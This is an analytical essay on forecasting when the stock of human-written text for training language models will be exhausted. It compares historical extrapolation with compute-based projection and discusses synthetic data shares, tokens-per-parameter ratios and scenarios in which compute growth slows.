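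Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens were generated for the model. If they all went into the mix, they made up about 40% of it.

The synthetic share is harder to work out from other disclosures. NVIDIA lists five collections of text, about 11 trillion tokens in total, that it first assembled for Nemotron 3 Nano in 2025. One collection of 336 billion tokens, or 3% of the total, is entirely synthetic. The others include an unstated amount of synthetic code and rephrased web text, so the synthetic share is at least 3%. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives only a combined total of 8.2 trillion tokens for web text, code, books, reasoning and synthetic data.

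A constant synthetic share delays the exhaustion date by a fixed amount. At K2-Horizon's 45%, a model needs 55% as much human text as it would with no synthetic text, which delays the date by about eight months under the historical method and ten under the compute-based method. To keep demand for human text constant, developers would have to raise the synthetic share every year. If total tokens grow 2.4x a year, a share of 45% would have to rise to 77% after one year and 91% after two.

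Most of Trinity Large's 40% synthetic share shouldn't be subtracted, however. About 6.5 trillion of its synthetic tokens are web pages that a model rephrased. Rephrasing reuses the same human text, much like a second epoch, and the effective stock already allows for the gain from reuse. Subtracting only the remaining 1.5 trillion or so, about 8% of the mix, delays the date by about a month instead of seven.

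*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose training data includes natural text, "semi-synthetic" text such as augmented web pages and new solutions to existing problems, and fully synthetic text, in which models wrote both the problems and the solutions. Only the fully synthetic part clearly reduces the need for human text, and even that part may depend on human documents. The K2 Team, for example, gave its models passages from an index of 994 million web documents to work from.

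Rephrased text might still be worth more than a plain repeat. *BeyondWeb* (2025) compares the two directly, using models with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were real web text and half were a rephrased version of the same text. The baseline model saw the real half twice instead, so both models had only 10 billion tokens of human text to learn from. Any advantage for the rephrased version is therefore a gain beyond repetition. A forecaster should include such a gain by raising the stock's multiplier of 3, without changing demand.

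A training set can also be entirely synthetic. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a corpus that models generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Small models trained on it scored higher on factual accuracy than models of similar size trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens. But such a model's knowledge depends on those articles. Asked about subjects outside them, one of these models declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but a developer that wants a model with broad knowledge still needs broad human text.

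Synthetic text may also change how many tokens a developer wants in total. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a version of the scaling laws with a term for the synthetic share, in which the gains from more tokens taper off earlier and larger models reach their best performance on comparatively few tokens. If this holds for the largest runs, the formula of 20 tokens per parameter overestimates total demand for a mostly synthetic training set, and subtracting the synthetic part from that total would still overestimate the demand for human text.

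## Why the two methods give different dates

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues used both methods to estimate when three stocks of data would run out. These are their median dates in decimal years (2024.5 is mid-2024), with 90% intervals.

| Stock | Historical extrapolation | Compute-based projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
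| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

The methods differ by only five months for high-quality text. The compute-based date is eight years later for low-quality text but seven years earlier for images.

The dates probably differ because historical extrapolation assumes a constant growth rate, while growth in the compute-based projection slows over time. Language datasets had doubled every 15.8 months, or grown 1.7x a year, and historical extrapolation continues that rate indefinitely. Compute-optimal tokens grow with the square root of compute, so on the median path of Epoch AI's compute projection they grow about 1.9x a year until 2030, 1.5x in the 2030s and 1.4x in the 2040s. A small stock of data runs out while the compute-based projection is still growing faster than the historical one, but a large stock can last into the years when compute-based growth is slower.

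Image datasets had doubled every 41.5 months, or grown 1.2x a year. The compute-based projection grows faster than that at every point before 2050, so it gives the earlier date for images.

### Recalculating the 2022 dates

The 2022 paper's central inputs don't fully reproduce its dates. For the historical method, I started from the largest datasets of October 2022 (2 trillion words and 3 billion images) and applied the growth rates above. For the compute-based text dates, I used the median compute path, 20 tokens per parameter and 0.8 words per token. No reliable scaling law existed for images, so I multiplied the 3 billion images by the square root of compute growth.

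| Stock | Central size in 2022 | Growth of the stock | Historical date | Compute-based date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 9 trillion words | 4.5% a year | late 2025 | mid-2024 |
| Low-quality text | 741 trillion words | 7.2% a year | late 2035 | 2033 |
| Images | 4.4 trillion images | 8.1% a year | 2059 or later | late 2038 |

The two dates fall in the same order as in the paper for high-quality text and images, but not for low-quality text, where the compute-based date now comes two years before the historical one. On these inputs, the compute-based projection is so far above the historical one by 2030 that the historical one doesn't reach it until about 2042. Both would then be at about 50,000 trillion words, almost 70 times the central estimate of the stock.

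A compute-based date of 2040.5 would require that year's largest run to use only about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but the compute projection's median is more than 100 times higher. Lopsided uncertainty may explain part of the difference. The top of the interval for low-quality text is almost 100 times the central estimate, and the bottom is about a tenth of it. The compute projection also has a long tail of slow paths. Both would push the median of thousands of simulated dates later than a date calculated from medians. But lopsided uncertainty about the text stock should delay the historical date too, and the paper's historical date is three years earlier than the recalculated one.

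The eight-year gap is therefore good evidence that the methods can diverge over large stocks, but poor evidence of how much. The image dates are even weaker evidence, because Villalobos and colleagues didn't know whether a few very large recent image datasets had started a faster trend. Their interval for the image stock, 8.1 trillion to 23 trillion, also excludes their median of 4.4 trillion. The lower end is probably a misprint for 0.81 trillion, which would put the median near the middle of the interval on a log scale.

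### Different starting levels

A historical extrapolation starts from the amount of text developers used, while a compute-based projection starts from the amount that would give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. For Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, the two amounts differ by a factor of four. Epoch AI lists PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and 580 billion words of training text, or about 725 billion tokens. The compute-optimal amount is 2.9 trillion tokens.

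By 2025 the difference had reversed. Llama 4 Behemoth's compute calls for about 13 trillion tokens, but Meta trained it on 30 trillion.

Epoch's 2024 starting points were closer, at 10 trillion tokens for the historical method and 13 trillion for the compute-based one. They agree partly by coincidence, because the first figure comes from developers who published their dataset sizes and the second from developers who kept them secret.

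The higher start makes the compute-based date about four months earlier when tokens grow 2.1x a year. If a forecaster had used Behemoth for both methods, the historical method would have started 2.3 times higher, a lead equal to about 13 months of growth.

The same difference shifts the date more when growth is slow. If tokens grew only 1.25x a year, a 2.3-fold difference would shift it by almost four years.

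### Different growth rates

Because D = √(r × C / 6), where r is the number of tokens per parameter, the yearly growth factors are related by:

g_D = √(g_C × g_r)

Here g_D is the growth factor for tokens, g_C for compute and g_r for the tokens-per-parameter ratio. A compute-based projection with a constant ratio sets g_r to 1. A historical extrapolation doesn't use the ratio, but combining it with a compute forecast implies a value for the ratio.

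If compute grows 4.5x a year, the middle of the measured range of 4x to 5x, each token growth rate implies the following:

| Token growth a year | Growth of the ratio | Growth of parameters | Ratio in 2030, starting from 20 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x (Epoch, 2022) | 0.64x | 2.6x | about 1 |
| 2.1x (constant ratio) | 1.0x | 2.1x | 20 |
| 2.4x (Epoch, 2024) | 1.3x | 1.9x | 88 |
| 3.7x (Epoch's current data page) | 3.0x | 1.2x | about 16,000 |

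If compute grows 4x to 5x a year, token growth of 2.4x a year implies that the ratio of training tokens to parameters rises 1.15x to 1.44x a year. Token growth of 3.7x a year implies that the ratio rises 2.7x to 3.4x a year.

In 2022, the historical rate implied that developers would use fewer tokens per parameter every year. The ratio had fallen among some of the largest models, from about 2 for GPT-3 in May 2020 to about 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, in October 2021. The 2024 rate implies that the ratio will rise.

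That revision changed which method gives the earlier date. With the 2022 inputs and the 2024 stock of 300 trillion tokens, the historical method gives a date of about late 2031 and the compute-based method about mid-2029. The 2024 historical rate and starting size come from a new fit to past datasets. With these values and the same stock, the historical date moves four years earlier, to late 2027, which is before the compute-based date.

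### Whether the ratio can keep rising

From GPT-3 to Behemoth, the ratio rose from about 2 to 104, roughly 2.2x a year. This increase had several causes:

- **The Chinchilla correction.** Moving from 2 to 20 tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of ten, and developers could make that change only once.
- **Sparsity.** A sparsity multiple of 3 for Behemoth accounts for another factor of three.
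- **Overtraining.** The remaining factor is about 1.7.

The trend looks much weaker after the correction. From Chinchilla to Llama 3.1-405B, both dense models, the ratio rose from 20 to 39 in a little over two years, or 1.3x a year. Dividing Behemoth's ratio of 104 by the sparsity multiple gives about 35, slightly below Llama's.

These few models are the best record available, but a threefold error in a dataset size would cause a ninefold error in a ratio calculated from compute.

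The ratio could keep rising 1.3x a year for some time. Starting at the compute-optimal ratio in 2024, developers would reach tenfold overtraining around 2033, and many already accept the extra training compute that this requires. If the ratio instead rose 3x a year, as 3.7x token growth implies, they would reach tenfold overtraining in 2026 and a hundredfold in early 2028. At a hundredfold, a compute-optimal run could reach the same loss with less than 20% of the compute, so token counts for the largest runs can't keep growing 3.7x a year for long.

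The supply of text also limits the rise. Developers overtrain partly because text has been cheap compared with compute. Epoch AI notes in the summary of its 2024 paper that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and predicts that this would reverse if data became a bottleneck. Developers who ran short of text could also undertrain, giving a larger model the same text. The ratio would then fall, while the historical method requires it to keep rising.

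A modest rise seems plausible until text becomes scarce or compute growth slows. Forecasters shouldn't extrapolate from the increase since GPT-3, because most of it came from correcting a mistake.

### A worked slowdown in compute

Even if the two methods started from the same level and growth rate, they would diverge once compute growth slowed, because the compute-based projection would slow with it while the historical trend line would continue at its original rate.

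Suppose compute grows 4.5x a year until January 2028 and 1.55x a year afterwards. The slower rate is close to one estimate of growth once budgets stop growing quickly. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start in January 2024 with a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for which 13 trillion tokens are compute-optimal.
2. Multiply compute by 4.5 for four years. The largest run in January 2028 uses about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and its compute-optimal dataset is about 260 trillion tokens.
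3. From then on, multiply tokens by √1.55, or about 1.25, each year.
4. Find the year in which tokens reach the stock.

In the historical method, token demand starts at 10 trillion and grows 2.4x every year. All the stocks in this example have a fixed size. The largest, 3,100 trillion tokens, is roughly what Villalobos and colleagues get when they include private platforms and messaging apps.

| Stock (tokens) | Historical extrapolation | Compute-based, no slowdown | Compute-based, slowdown in 2028 |
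|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | mid-2026 | late 2026 | late 2026 |
| 400 trillion | early 2028 | mid-2028 | end of 2029 |
| 1,000 trillion | early 2029 | late 2029 | early 2034 |
| 3,100 trillion | mid-2030 | early 2031 | early 2039 |

Comparing the historical date with the compute-based date after a slowdown shows how much each cause contributes. A positive number means that cause makes the compute-based date later.

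| Cause | 100 trillion | 400 trillion | 3,100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level (13 trillion against 10 trillion) | −4 months | −4 months | −4 months |
| Growth before the slowdown (2.1x against 2.4x) | +5 months | +8 months | +13 months |
| Slowdown in compute | 0 | +17 months | +96 months |
| Total | +1 month | +21 months | +105 months |

For the smallest stock, the effects of the different starting levels and growth rates almost cancel out. For the largest, the slowdown in compute growth causes more than 90% of the gap between the two dates. After the slowdown, tokens take more than three years to double, compared with about nine and a half months on the historical line. Each doubling of the stock therefore widens the gap by almost two and a half years.

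The historical line also becomes hard to believe after the slowdown. If tokens grow 2.4x a year while compute grows 1.55x, parameter count must fall by about a third every year. In this example, the leading model would shrink from about 10 trillion parameters in January 2028 to 3.4 trillion in mid-2030. Tokens per parameter would rise from 32 to more than 900, about 46 times the compute-optimal level. A developer could train such a model but would need a strong reason to keep shrinking its best model.

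When compute growth slows matters as much as how far it falls. If compute kept growing 4.5x a year until 2030, a stock of 400 trillion tokens would still run out in mid-2028, but a stock of 3,100 trillion would run out in 2034 instead of 2039. If the slowdown came in 2028 but growth fell to 1.4x a year, the 3,100 trillion tokens would last until late 2042.

Growth of the stock also becomes important. If the stock is 3,100 trillion tokens in January 2028 and grows 7.5% a year, the historical date moves about three months later. The compute-based date moves from 2039 to late 2044, because demand then grows only about 16% a year faster than supply.

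Epoch AI's compute projection already includes a smaller slowdown, so its median path reaches 400 trillion tokens only around 2030. Reading the 2028 date for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as a compute forecast would require faster growth than the projection includes.

### Testing both 2022 methods

Later models provide a test of what each method implied in 2022. The table converts the inputs used for the recalculated dates to tokens and compares them with the largest clearly disclosed datasets.

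| Date | Historical extrapolation | Compute-based projection | Largest disclosed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 5.5 trillion | 10 trillion | 15 trillion (Llama 3) |
| April 2025 | 9.3 trillion | 20 trillion | 36 trillion (Qwen3) |

Both methods' projections were too low, but the compute-based one was closer each time. By April 2025, the historical projection was too low by a factor of almost four, and the compute-based one by a factor of less than two. The historical growth rate came mostly from models trained before Chinchilla, whereas the scaling law included Chinchilla's correction immediately.

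This is a small test, and the compute-based method did better partly by luck. The developers who published these datasets weren't training the largest models, and they used many more tokens per parameter than the method assumes. Qwen3 used less than a twentieth of the compute projected for April 2025, but almost twice the projected amount of text.

The compute-based method also depends on having the right scaling law. A forecaster using it in 2021 would have relied on the older law from Kaplan and colleagues, under which compute growth of 4.5x a year gives token growth of about 1.5x, compared with 2.1x under the newer law. Villalobos and colleagues warned in 2022 that the newer law might also be wrong.

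### Which method to trust

The methods agree when the stock is small enough to run out before compute growth slows. In the worked case, that means a stock of less than about 260 trillion tokens, the size of the compute-optimal dataset at the start of 2028. The dates then differ by at most a few months, much less than the uncertainty that comes from estimating the stock. Past datasets grew because compute grew, so both dates would still be too early if compute growth slowed unexpectedly in the next year or two.

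For near dates, the historical method has some advantages. It needs only a starting size and a growth rate, while the compute-based method needs the largest run's compute, the share spent on pretraining, the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and an overtraining factor. Developers now publish little about the compute of their largest runs, and reinforcement learning makes total compute a poor guide to pretraining compute. Dataset sizes already reflect developers' choices about sparsity and overtraining. A forecaster who wants a date before 2028 can reasonably extend the recent growth of the largest datasets, starting from the newest disclosed one.

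The compute-based method is better for later dates and larger stocks because a forecaster can include limits on money, power and chips. Villalobos and colleagues called extending the historical trend "likely to be misleading". If compute growth for the largest run slowed in 2028 to 2.5x a year, the growth rate Epoch AI gives for sales of AI computing power, compute-optimal tokens would grow about 1.6x a year and reach 3,100 trillion in 2033. That is three years later than the historical trend gives, but six years earlier than if compute grew 1.55x a year.

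The compute-based method is also better when developers change how they train models. If a new scaling law or model design changes the best ratio, a forecaster can put the new ratio straight into the formula. A regression's slope reflects the change only after years of new models, and the forecast may then project a one-time jump as permanent growth.

A forecaster can combine the strengths of both methods by starting from a real dataset and deriving its growth rate from compute. Growing Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 by 2.1x a year gives about 270 trillion in January 2028, close to the 260 trillion in the worked case. The forecaster can then add any expected rise in the ratio explicitly.
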